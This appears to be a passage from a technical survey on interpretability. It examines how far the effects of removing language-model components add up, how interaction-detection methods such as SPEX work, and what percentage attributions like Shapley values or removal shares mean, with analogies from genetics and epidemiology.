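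## How nearly additive language models are in practice

Most of the failures described so far come from constructed examples or a few well-studied circuits. They show that a sum of single effects can mispredict a joint effect, but not how often this happens in a trained language model. Several experiments have measured this by removing random combinations of components, and a sum often predicted the results well.

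### Sixteen features, kept or removed

Ma and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position, removed some of them from the activation, and ran the later layers. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the model's original activation.

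Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them per prompt, fitted a sum of single effects to 256, and tested it on the other 128. The output g(S), where S is the set of features kept, was usually a difference between two logits. Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR):

SAR₁ = average of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

Here a(S) is the best-fitting constant plus one number for each feature in S. A residual of 0.05 means the sum of single effects explains 95% of the variance across subsets. SAR₂ is the same measure, except that the fit can also include a number for each pair of features in S.

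If a fair coin toss decides whether each feature stays, the residual is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions:

SAR₁ = Σ (¼)^|B| × (average of Δ_B)² / variance of g(S)

The sum runs over every set B of two or more features. Δ_B is the joint term of B from the inclusion-exclusion expansion, averaged over all states of the other features. For a two-input AND gate, the joint term is 1 and the variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is (1/16) / (3/16) = ⅓. An OR gate also gives ⅓. XOR gives 1, so the best additive fit is no better than always guessing the average.

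Ma and colleagues also prove that a small residual limits ranking errors. For two subsets drawn at random, the penalty is the squared difference between their true outputs if the fit ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The average penalty, divided by the average squared difference over all pairs, can't exceed SAR₁. The bound holds because SAR₁ already counts the errors that cause a wrong ranking. For example, if one subset's true output is 2 higher than the other's and the fit predicts a tie or the reverse, its errors on the two subsets must differ by at least 2.

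An additive fit can rank inputs correctly and still leave a large residual. The best additive fit to an AND gate predicts −¼ when neither input is on, ¼ when one is on and ¾ when both are. It correctly places "both" above everything else, so its ranking error is zero, even though a third of the gate's variance comes from the interaction between the inputs. Good rankings are therefore weaker evidence of additivity than small residuals.

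### Small residuals and good rankings

Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median residual was positive in all of them, though many of the medians were small. In control runs, where the output was a linear function of the activation, the median residual was zero to within rounding error, so the calculation itself does not produce the positive values. The table shows the median residual over 1,000 prompts at one fairly late layer of each of the three main models.

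| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choice of pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Factual completion | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Names task | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The figures for the names task are low even though heads interact strongly in GPT-2 Small's circuit for it. They come from a different model and a different kind of experiment, which removes features at a late layer. Removing features there doesn't change the output of any earlier head, so it can't make an earlier backup head take over.

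Across these 18 settings, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978 when the fit used only single effects and 0.996 when it also included pairs. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, the predictions were worse than with pairs in all 18 settings, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more numbers to fit.

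Even with a correlation of 0.978, the sum of single effects gave the wrong direction for the change in output from removing the missing features in about 9% of held-out subsets, on average. Including pairs reduced this to about 5%. Many of these errors probably involve small changes, which add little to the residual but still matter to someone who wants to know the direction of an effect.

### Why steering is less additive

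In the same study, Ma and colleagues got a very different result from steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 published directions for Llama 3.1 8B, one at each of 16 layers, and added them in 1,024 combinations. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

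Single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained and reached a rank correlation of 0.587. Adding pairs lowered the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779. Pairs raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, where the model with pairs probably fitted noise. Fitting error also inflates the unexplained share for single effects, which was estimated at 78% when there were 256 combinations to fit instead of 512.

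Steering gives effects more opportunities to interact. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which later directions are added, and the combined change may take the model to states it rarely reaches without steering. The threshold in accuracy can also create interactions. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It is good evidence against choosing a combination of steering directions by adding up their separate effects on accuracy, but weaker evidence about interactions in the logits.

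### An average effect is not a removal effect

A small residual supports the additive form, but it doesn't support every way of calculating the scores. In the experiments on 16 active features, a feature's fitted score estimates its average effect over all combinations of the other 15 being present or absent, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. A removal effect is the feature's effect in only one of those combinations, where the other 15 are all present. For an AND gate with ten inputs, each input has an average effect of 1/512 but a removal effect of 1.

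Random subsets also give little information about states close to the intact model. About 79% of the subsets of 16 features keep between 6 and 10 of them, while only 17 of the 65,536 remove one feature or none. An additive fit could therefore be badly wrong about all 16 single-feature removals and still have a very small residual.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) showed how much the choice of score matters. Its method, COAR, sets the weights of a random few percent of a network's components to zero, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then uses linear regression to give each component one score.

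One test on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, estimated a score for each filter from 100,000 runs, each with a random 5% of the filters removed. On new random sets of the same size, the summed scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing filters one at a time. Both methods add up one score per filter. The improvement comes from measuring each filter's effect while about 1,100 others are missing, as in the test.

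COAR also worked for two language models. Shah and colleagues scored 64,512 weight vectors in GPT-2 by their effect on next-word prediction in children's stories. They scored 55,552 blocks of weights in Phi-2, a Microsoft model, by their effect on its answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Share of components removed in the test | GPT-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2.5%, as in the fit | 0.85 | 0.66 |
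| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.85 means the scores account for about 72% of the variance, and 0.66 means about 44%. These models therefore look much less additive than the SAE features did. But some of the difference comes from sampling error rather than interactions, because 64,512 scores were estimated from only 200,000 runs, and 55,552 from only 100,000.

COAR scores also depend on how many components are removed during the fit. In ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% of the filters removed predicted the effects of small removals better, and scores fitted with 10% removed predicted the effects of large ones better. If effects were exactly additive, the two sets of scores would agree apart from sampling error, so a COAR score is best read as a component's average effect when a stated fraction of components is removed.

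Choosing a set of components to remove for a purpose is harder than predicting the effect of random removals, because a search for the most extreme predicted effect tends to favour sets on which the scores are wrong. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to pick eight ResNet-50 filters whose removal should make the network forget the class "chain-link fence". Removing them cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and hardly changed overall accuracy. In another image classifier, which they had trained to call any image with a small blue square an aeroplane, removing 25 filters chosen using the scores raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Additive scores can therefore be useful even when they are far from perfectly accurate, at least in image classifiers.

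*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found an advantage in removing many components at once, in models that answer questions about images. Removing one attention head at a time made no significant difference for most samples. Scores from runs with more than half of the heads removed identified smaller sets of heads that preserved the behaviour equally well.

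### Searching for the few interactions that matter

If a few joint effects account for most of what single effects miss, a researcher could add just those to the explanation. Finding them is difficult because even 100 components can form about 75 million sets of five, before counting sets of other sizes.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds such interactions among up to about 1,000 parts of a model's input, such as words or sentences. The method masks different subsets of the input and writes the output as a weighted sum of parity functions. The parity function for a set T of parts is +1 if an even number of them are unmasked and −1 if an odd number are, and its weight is the Fourier coefficient F(T). The squared coefficients, excluding the constant term, sum to the variance of the output over random masks. SAR₁ is the share of this variance that comes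 from sets of two or more parts.

The search relies on most coefficients being close to zero:

1. SPEX chooses masks in a pattern that lets it calculate 256 sums, each of which combines many unknown coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large one.
2. It repeats the measurements with some parts switched from masked to unmasked or the reverse. F(T) changes sign in the results if the switch affects an odd number of T's members. Switching each part separately would identify T but would need n repeats for n parts. An error-correcting code reduces this to about 5 log₂ n.
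3. It uses the coefficients found so far to correct the other sums, then tries again to identify the large coefficients in them.

The procedure uses three such patterns and runs the model about 20,000 times for 100 parts. On long inputs, it predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than additive methods. For example, in a film review with the phrase "never fails to impress", additive scores assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX assigns it to the two words together.

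*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a further regularity. When a large interaction involves several parts, the smaller sets within it usually have large coefficients too. In the sentiment and image-captioning tasks it examined, this held for more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one member. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which learn such nested patterns efficiently, to the outputs for random masks. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest ones, and about 200 are enough.

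ProxySPEX predicted outputs 15% to 25% better than LASSO, an additive regression that sets unhelpful scores to zero. LASSO is a strong additive baseline because, like COAR, it fits average effects to random removals. In the earlier tests of SPEX, SHAP scores predicted outputs less accurately than always guessing the average output.

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, give an example where detecting an interaction changed which words a user should replace to fix a model's errors. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, which leaves no dilemma. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, still answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failure to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX detected a joint effect of the two uses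 of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

These methods can fail when the interactions don't have the structure they assume. If thousands of coefficients are of similar size, nearly every sum in SPEX contains several large ones, and the decoding fails. Even a simple AND or OR of ten components has 1,023 coefficients of equal size besides the constant, so a sparse search is poorly suited to a large group of backups. ProxySPEX has trouble with functions that are sparse but not nested. In an XOR, for example, neither input has any effect on average, so a tree that chooses one split at a time doesn't improve its fit by splitting on either one first. Simulations by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that the trees do badly on sparse functions of this kind.

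The trees can also have interactions that the network lacks. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them back. Their method had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction is noisy. For interactions of k out of n components, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 components, or when the runs far outnumber nᵏ⁻¹, which is 10,000 for three-way interactions among 100 attention heads.

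### Conditions that favour additivity

Smaller changes have more nearly additive effects, as the bound on INT implies. If the curvature of the later layers is roughly constant, halving every change halves the single effects but quarters the pair effects, so the interactions' share of the variance should fall to about a quarter of what it was. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. A sum of single effects is therefore more reliable when a researcher turns features down slightly than when they delete them. On the number-comparison task in Gemma 3 1B, the residual also rose with the number of features changed, from 4.6% with 6 features to 8.2% with 16 and 8.7% with 20.

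Later layers usually leave less computation in which effects can interact. Ma and colleagues compared the earliest and latest sampled layers for three behaviours in the three main models. The early residuals ranged from 11% to 28%, and eight of the nine were lower at the late layer. For copying, the residual fell from 11.2% to 1.2% in Gemma 3 4B but rose from 20% to 26% in Llama. Llama's residuals for comparing numbers were 32%, 13%, 6% and 21% at layers 8, 16, 21 and 27. The table of small residuals above used layer 21, so it makes Llama look more additive than it was at the other three layers.

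Additivity can instead decrease with depth when the components are attention heads and the output is accuracy. Butler and colleagues removed heads from groups of three layers in Llama 3.1 8B as it answered history questions. In layers 1 to 3, the heads contributed mostly independently. In layers 30 to 32, interactions mattered much more, especially between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer do not feed one another, so their interactions must arise later, either in the remaining layers or in the step from logits to a right or wrong answer. With so few layers left, that final step is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not test this.

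Whether features have additive effects can depend on the choice of basis, even when two bases describe the same part of the activation. Suppose three features contribute (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network applies a ReLU to each coordinate and adds the results. Each feature alone gives an output of 1, and all three together give 3, so their effects are additive. The same activation, (1, 1, 1), is also the sum of (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). Each of these alone gives an output of 4/3, because the ReLU sets the negative coordinate to zero. Their separate effects add up to 4, but the output with all three is still 3.

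Ma and colleagues made this comparison in real models by replacing the 16 learned features' contributions with randomly rotated combinations that had the same total and spanned the same directions. The learned features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the rotations. The advantage was much smaller for comparing numbers in Mistral, where the medians were 0.065 and 0.066 and the features beat the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

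This is some of the best evidence that SAE features correspond to something in how the later layers work, since reconstruction alone could not distinguish a basis from its rotation. It doesn't show that SAE features are the most additive basis available, and a better reconstruction doesn't identify a more additive basis. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, the residual on a prompt correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with how often predictions got the direction of an effect wrong, while the SAE's reconstruction error correlated at −0.11 to −0.01.

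Redundancy can make effects non-additive even if the changes to each component are modest and the labels are right. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this for the names task in GPT-2 Small, where the logit difference was 2.57 on the paper's prompts. Removing the three Name Movers and their eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each of the eleven separately.

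The sum of separate removal effects can also be larger than the effect of removing the components together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads on passages that repeat earlier text. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition, depending on the model. In the four models where these five mattered by themselves, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of the larger group they belong to was well over the effect of removing the whole group. Multiplying removal effects by a constant therefore can't correct for joint action in general, because the sum was too small for the Name Movers and their backups and too large for the induction heads.

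## What a component's share of an outcome can mean

Researchers often summarise a score as a percentage, as in "this component accounts for 40% of the behaviour". The percentage is the component's score divided by some total, usually the gap between the normal output and the baseline output. Its meaning depends on what the score measures, which varies widely. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 86% for the number helix is a gain from restoring it. The figure of up to 63.7% for five induction heads is a loss from removing them, and the under 15% for the attention heads of the elliptic-curve transformer is a fraction of variance.

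### Four readings of one percentage

Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 1 when the whole network runs normally and 0 when every component is at baseline. Components A and A′ are duplicates, and the pair contributes 0.6 in total whether one or both are running. Component B independently adds 0.4.

| Reading of the share | Question | A | A′ | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if removed | How much weaker is the behaviour without this component? | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
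| Gain if restored alone | How much of the behaviour appears with only this component running? | 60% | 60% | 40% | 160% |
| Average over orders (Shapley) | What is a fair way to divide the total? | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Fraction of variance | How much of the output's variation goes with this component's state? | 21% | 21% | 37% | 79% |

B doesn't interact with anything, so three of the readings give it exactly 40%, and its fraction of variance is close to that. A's share ranges from 0% to 60%. Removing A alone wouldn't weaken the behaviour at all, though someone who reads that A accounts for 30% might expect it to weaken by 30%. The variance row assumes that a fair coin flip decides whether each component runs, and the missing 21% comes from the interaction between the duplicates.

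These questions can also have different answers in trained networks. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the table's other rows. On a task where the target is ab + c, they restored each attention head's output in a corrupted run. At their best layers, the three heads moved the prediction by similar amounts (0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations). When they instead removed the heads from a normal run, one head had a peak effect of 0.076, about five times the 0.015 and 0.016 of the others.

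### Shares above 100% and below zero

A component's share can exceed 100% even in an additive network. If one component adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 1, the total is 2, and their shares are 150% and −50%. Shapley values give the same percentages here. They always sum to 100%, but individual shares can still be negative or exceed 100%.

Shares can also sum to more than 100% when components are in series. When Gupta and colleagues restored the whole residual stream after any one of TabPFN's 18 layers, the prediction recovered almost completely. Each layer thus "accounts for" about 100% of the behaviour, and the 18 shares sum to about 1,800%. The clean stream at any depth contains all the information the later layers use, so this result doesn't locate the computation in any particular layer.

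The usual formula for recovery is

(patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

A recovery above 100% means the patched output overshoots the clean output. If the clean output is 4, the corrupted output is 2 and the patched output is 4.5, the recovery is 125%. This can happen because the rest of the network is still in its corrupted state, including any part that would normally limit the restored component's effect.

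Gupta and colleagues saw such recoveries when they corrupted only the feature b and then restored the attention output at one feature's position at a time. In the first five layers, restoring b's position recovered more than 100% of the gap. Restoring a's position recovered about 55%, although a itself had not changed. Presumably attention had copied information about b to a's position, which the network must do to multiply a by b.

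They also removed the attention output at each position from a normal run. At the layers with the largest effects, the shares were 37% for a, 39% for b, 1% for c and 108% for the position that holds the label, a total of 185%. These percentages have a different denominator, the size of the normal output (4.117). Removing the attention output at the label position lowered the prediction by 4.44, to −0.32. Gupta and colleagues warn that the change of sign makes the ratio unstable and doesn't indicate a stronger effect. Zero is an arbitrary point on the scale of a regression target. If all the outputs were 10 units higher, the same drop would be a share of 31%.

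The 1% for c is also easy to misread. Gupta and colleagues call c dispensable, yet it supplies half of the target's variance, because ab and c are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The two figures are compatible because the 1% measures the effect of removing the attention output at c's position, not of removing c. That removal leaves c in the residual stream, where the label's position can still read it.

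Some recoveries were negative on a harder task, where the target is the square of the sum of 50 features. Restoring one head at layer 17 moved the prediction away from its clean value by 25.5% of the gap, and restoring another at layer 13 did so by 18.5%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the clean activation and a corrupted run that has already diverged. So a share of −25.5% doesn't show that the head moves the prediction away from the right answer in a normal run.

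Gupta and colleagues' first choice of corruption for this task caused a different problem. It shifted some features up and others down, and the shifts nearly cancelled. The average gap between clean and corrupted predictions was therefore only about 0.05, compared with 1.81 for the corruption they finally used. A change of 0.01 is 20% of the smaller gap and 0.6% of the larger one. Some of the recoveries looked large, but they varied with the random seed, and the team discarded them.

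A whole circuit's share of a model's accuracy can also exceed 100%. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) identifies a 50-component circuit for the logarithm symbol in a transformer that writes formulas to fit data. On formulas that were not used to find the circuit, the circuit ranked that symbol first 66% of the time and the full model did so 31% of the time, so the circuit "accounts for" 213% of the model's accuracy.

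### Bricks, mortar and the causes of disease

Biologists argued about such shares long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He argues that when causes interact, we can't assign a separate quantity of the outcome to each, so we can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

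The second wall is an AND gate because it requires both workers. Removing either worker leaves no wall, so the share lost is 100%.

Epidemiologists met the same arithmetic in populations. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed that a disease occurs when a complete set of causes comes together, each of which the set needs. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the model with a light switch, which works only if there is also power, sound wiring and a working bulb. They then give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

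| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would have been 3 instead of 12 if they had not smoked, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. The rate would have been 4 if they had not drunk, so alcohol accounts for 67%, and the two shares sum to 142%.

The simplest way to explain these rates is to divide the 12 cases into 1 that would occur anyway, 3 that need only smoking, 2 that need only alcohol and 6 that need both. Preventing either exposure prevents those 6, so both shares include them. A case that needs ten causes counts towards ten shares, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of the shares has no upper limit. If ten components in a network form an AND gate, each has a removal share of 100%, so their shares sum to 1,000%.

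So a large share for one cause doesn't limit the shares of the others. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much that less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply a fallacy, because one case can have several causes. The inference "attention heads account for 70%, so the MLPs account for at most 30%" has the same flaw.

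People make a similar mistake about what remains to be discovered. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes reports that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer, which some readers took to mean that the other 75% was not understood. But the known factors may act only in combination with unknown ones, so unknown causes may also have a role in that 25%. For circuits, the share left for the other components can be negative. Removing the 26 heads of the names circuit in GPT-2 Small did 129% as much damage as removing all 144 heads, which leaves −29% for the other 118.

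Removal shares can also be too small. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) note that lawyers have treated the attributable fraction as the likelihood that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. If an exposure causes an illness that something else would soon have caused anyway, the case may be etiologic but not excess. Similarly, if a Name Mover head writes the answer but a backup would write it if the head were removed, the head's removal share is small because the network doesn't depend on it.

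One remedy is to give joint effects their own shares. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for combinations of causes, which sum to 100%. For the division of cases above, the weights would be 8% for the background, 25% for smoking alone, 17% for alcohol alone and 50% for the two together. These weights make it clear that half of the cases need both. The expansion into single and joint terms does the same for a network, but its terms can be negative. For the duplicates A and A′, the terms would be 60%, 60% and −60%, which are hard to interpret as shares.

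### Why a fraction of variance depends on the sample

Geneticists got around the problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of a population's variation than another, even though neither can be given particular credit in a single case. Lewontin objects that the answer describes that population and generally can't be applied to another.

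Suppose half of the population smokes and half drinks, independently. Then smoking accounts for 51% of the variance in cancer rates between people, alcohol for 36% and their interaction for 13%. If 90% smoke instead, smoking's share falls to 18% and alcohol's rises to 77%, although the four rates in the table are the same. This happens because smoking now varies less from person to person, and more of the drinkers are smokers, for whom drinking is especially harmful.

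A cause's fraction of the variance is also not the amount that would disappear if the cause stopped varying. If 10% of people smoke, the variance is 5.74. It falls to 1 if nobody smokes but rises to 16 if everybody does, because drinking makes a bigger difference among smokers. Lewontin gives similar examples for genes and environments.

For a network, the population is the set of prompts, or the set of random removals. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt accounts for none of the variance across prompts, even if the behaviour collapses without it, just as a gene that everyone carries contributes nothing to heritability. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses whether the standard distribution should be uniform, suited to the researcher's interests, or the one that history happened to produce. Interpretability researchers face the same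 choice between balanced templates, prompts written for the study and ordinary text.

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the causes are additive, so that each makes the same difference whatever the state of the others. Their estimated effects then hold for any population. But he warns against inferring additivity from a small interaction term over a limited range, because interactions are often larger outside that range. The same doubt applies to the small residuals in language models, most of which come from removing about half of a set of features.

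### Fair shares and causal questions

Defenders of Shapley values can accept all this and still divide the wall. Shapley's method starts from conditions that a fair division should meet. The parts sum to the total, players who always contribute equally receive equal parts, and a player who never contributes receives nothing. If the same players take part in two games, each player's part in the combined game is the sum of that player's parts in the two games. This last condition is often called additivity, but it concerns adding games and doesn't require the players' effects to add. For every v, exactly one division meets all the conditions.

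On this view, Lewontin showed only that no physical measurement can divide the wall. If the wall is worth 100 and takes both workers to build, paying each 50 is still fair. In the cancer example, smoking and drinking together raise the rate by 11. Smoking adds 3 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, an average of 6, and drinking adds an average of 5. The fair shares are therefore 55% for smoking and 45% for drinking.

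Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) reply, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that these mathematical properties don't make the values a suitable measure of importance. They argue that fixing the problems that arise requires further choices, including causal reasoning that the axioms don't supply. In the wall example, an employer can use the figure of 50% to divide a payment, but not to predict what happens if one worker goes home, since the whole wall would then be lost. The axioms also take v as given, so they don't help anyone choose the baseline.

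Interpretability researchers usually want to know what will happen if they disable, restore or edit a component, not how to divide a payment fairly. But a fair share averages the component's effect over many situations, most of which the researchers will never create.

### Why equal treatment of duplicates spoils a ranking

Requiring a score to be fair can even prevent it from picking the best components. Take A, A′ and B again, and suppose a researcher wants to find the single component, and then the pair, that preserves the most of the behaviour when all other components are held at baseline.

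The best single component is A or its duplicate A′, either of which gives 0.6, while B gives 0.4. The best pair is B with either A or A′, which gives 1, while A and A′ together give only 0.6.

Now consider any score that treats duplicates equally, so that A and A′ both receive a and B receives b. There are three possibilities:

- If b is greater than a, the top component is B, so the ranking is wrong at size one.
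- If b is less than a, the top two are A and A′, so the ranking is wrong at size two.
- If b equals a, all three tie. A random order is right at both sizes only if it starts with a duplicate and continues with B, which has a probability of one third.

No such score can reliably be right at both sizes, even if computed exactly. Removal effects (0, 0 and 0.4) and Shapley values (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) rank B first and fail at size one, while solo effects (0.6, 0.6 and 0.4) rank the duplicates first and fail at size two. Shapley values can't avoid this problem because their definition requires duplicates to get equal scores.

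The order A, B, A′ is correct. It ranks one duplicate first and the other last, so no score that depends only on what each component does can produce it. A researcher can find it by measuring again after each choice, because once A is in the set, A′ adds nothing and B adds 0.4. This procedure handles duplicates but can miss both halves of an AND gate.

### Two rankings tested on trained networks

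Individual scores also failed to identify a small working circuit in van Breda and Acar's formula-writing transformer. They replaced each component's output with its average over 1,000 formulas and recorded how much the logit for the sine symbol changed. They call this direct logit attribution, but it is a removal effect. They then replaced every component and restored them one by one, starting with the one with the largest effect. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the circuit met their performance standard only when it included almost the whole model.

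The scores were measured with the rest of the network intact, but the first components were restored to a network with almost everything else missing. Removing a component that depends on many others can have a large effect, even if restoring it does nothing until those others are restored too. When van Breda and Acar replaced outputs with values from contrasting formulas instead of averages, improvement came earlier, but the circuit still needed many components.

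Their own method searches over whole sets of components. It tries many combinations, penalises each for its size and for any shortfall in performance, and samples more like the successful ones. For the sine symbol, it found a circuit of 57 components that always ranked the symbol among its top three, as the full model did. Across all the symbols, the circuits contained 40% to 78% of the model, so even searching over sets didn't produce very small circuits. Only 13 of the 28 circuits passed all of van Breda and Acar's tests.

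Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two rankings in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A reward model's score is a projection of the final residual stream onto one direction, so direct attribution can divide it into a term for each attention and MLP layer. Nadaf compared these terms with the effects of noising, which inserted each layer's activations from a rejected response into the run on the preferred one. For an example about helpfulness in the Skywork model, the leaders were:

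| Rank | Direct attribution | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP (5.60) | First MLP (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP (1.90) | Second MLP (11.53) |
| 3 | Third-to-last MLP (0.91) | First attention layer (6.09) |

Over all 64 layers, the rank correlation between the sizes of the two scores was −0.445. The correlation averaged −0.256 over three kinds of example in Skywork and −0.027 in a second model, ArmoRM. But early layers don't always have the largest scores under noising. On an example about correctness in Skywork, attention layers in the middle of the model had the largest scores.

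In this comparison, the direct attribution result has much more evidence behind it than the noising result. The last MLP was among the top ten by direct attribution for at least 192 of 200 pairs of responses in every category and both models, but Nadaf ran the noising experiment on only one pair per category.

The disagreement isn't necessarily evidence of interaction either, because direct attribution leaves out indirect effects. Suppose an early layer writes 1 to the output direction, and a late layer reads that value and writes five times as much. The direct attributions are 1 and 5. Removing the early layer reduces the output by 6, because the late layer then writes nothing, while removing the late layer reduces it by 5. Removal therefore reverses the ranking given by direct attribution, even though everything is linear.

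Nadaf suggests that removing a late MLP has little effect because parallel paths compensate for it. That can't explain the result for the last MLP, since no layer comes after it to compensate. A difference in baseline could explain it instead. If the attribution is relative to zero, an MLP that adds about 5.6 to the score of both responses gets a large attribution, but swapping its output between the responses changes almost nothing.

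The largest noising effect, 30.31, is also a poor measure of a component's share, because it is nearly five times the average score gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses. The two responses contain different words at the same positions, so inserting early activations from one into the other may create a state that no real text would produce.

### What to report with a share

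Readers can interpret a share when they can reconstruct the experiment behind it. They first need the raw effect and the total in their original units, which would show both TabPFN's near-zero gap and the change of sign behind its 108%. The report also has to name the baseline, because the word "removed" does not specify it.

To interpret a component's share of an outcome, readers need to know whether the component was removed or restored and the state of the rest of the network. "Removing A from the intact network does not change the score" and "restoring A alone raises the score by 0.6" include this information, but "A accounts for 30%" does not.

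Every reading of a component's share depends on the choice of inputs, and averaging over inputs can conceal interactions. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a group of two people. One becomes ill if exposed to either or both of two causes, and the other only if exposed to both. The average risk is 50% with either cause alone and 100% with both, which looks additive even though the causes interact in both people. A network that uses an OR gate on half of its prompts and an AND gate on the other half would give the same averages. The interaction term is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate, so its mean is zero. Researchers should therefore calculate the interaction term for each prompt and report its mean absolute value as well as its mean.

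Selecting a set of components requires testing the set as a whole, once by removing all of it and once by keeping only that set. For A and A′, the separate removal effects sum to 0, but removing both lowers the outcome by 0.6. Their solo effects sum to 1.2, but keeping only those two gives 0.6. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that a faithfulness test is also a joint removal, since it removes every component outside the circuit. Its result can therefore differ from the sum of those components' separate effects.

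The difference between the joint effect of several components and the sum of their separate effects is a simple measure of interaction. For a single component, the difference between its noising and denoising effects (INT) also measures interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it.

These checks take little compute. For each pair of prompts, noising and denoising each head of GPT-2 Small takes 288 runs, plus one clean and one corrupted run. Testing a chosen set of heads both ways adds two more, for a total of 292. Removing each pair of heads in turn would take 10,296.

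### When a plain ranking is enough

A plain ranking still works well for deciding what to test next. Nadaf recommends direct attribution for exploration but not for causal claims, and its speed is a good reason to use it that way. On the Skywork model, attribution took about 10 seconds for a pair of responses, while noising all 64 layers took about 30 minutes.

In screening, missing an important component is worse than including a useless one, because later tests can remove the useless one. Combining the top components from a removal ranking and a solo ranking makes sense because together they cover the inputs of AND and OR gates. The combined list can still miss a component that has a backup and also needs a partner. Removing it does nothing because the backup takes over, and restoring it alone does nothing because the partner is absent. A low rank therefore isn't enough to dismiss a component.

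A ranking is useful for more than screening when effects are nearly additive, as they often are for small changes to features in late layers. Researchers can check for near-additivity by using the individual scores to predict the effects of random sets of components, then measuring the actual effects of some of those sets. The sets should resemble the ones they intend to use.
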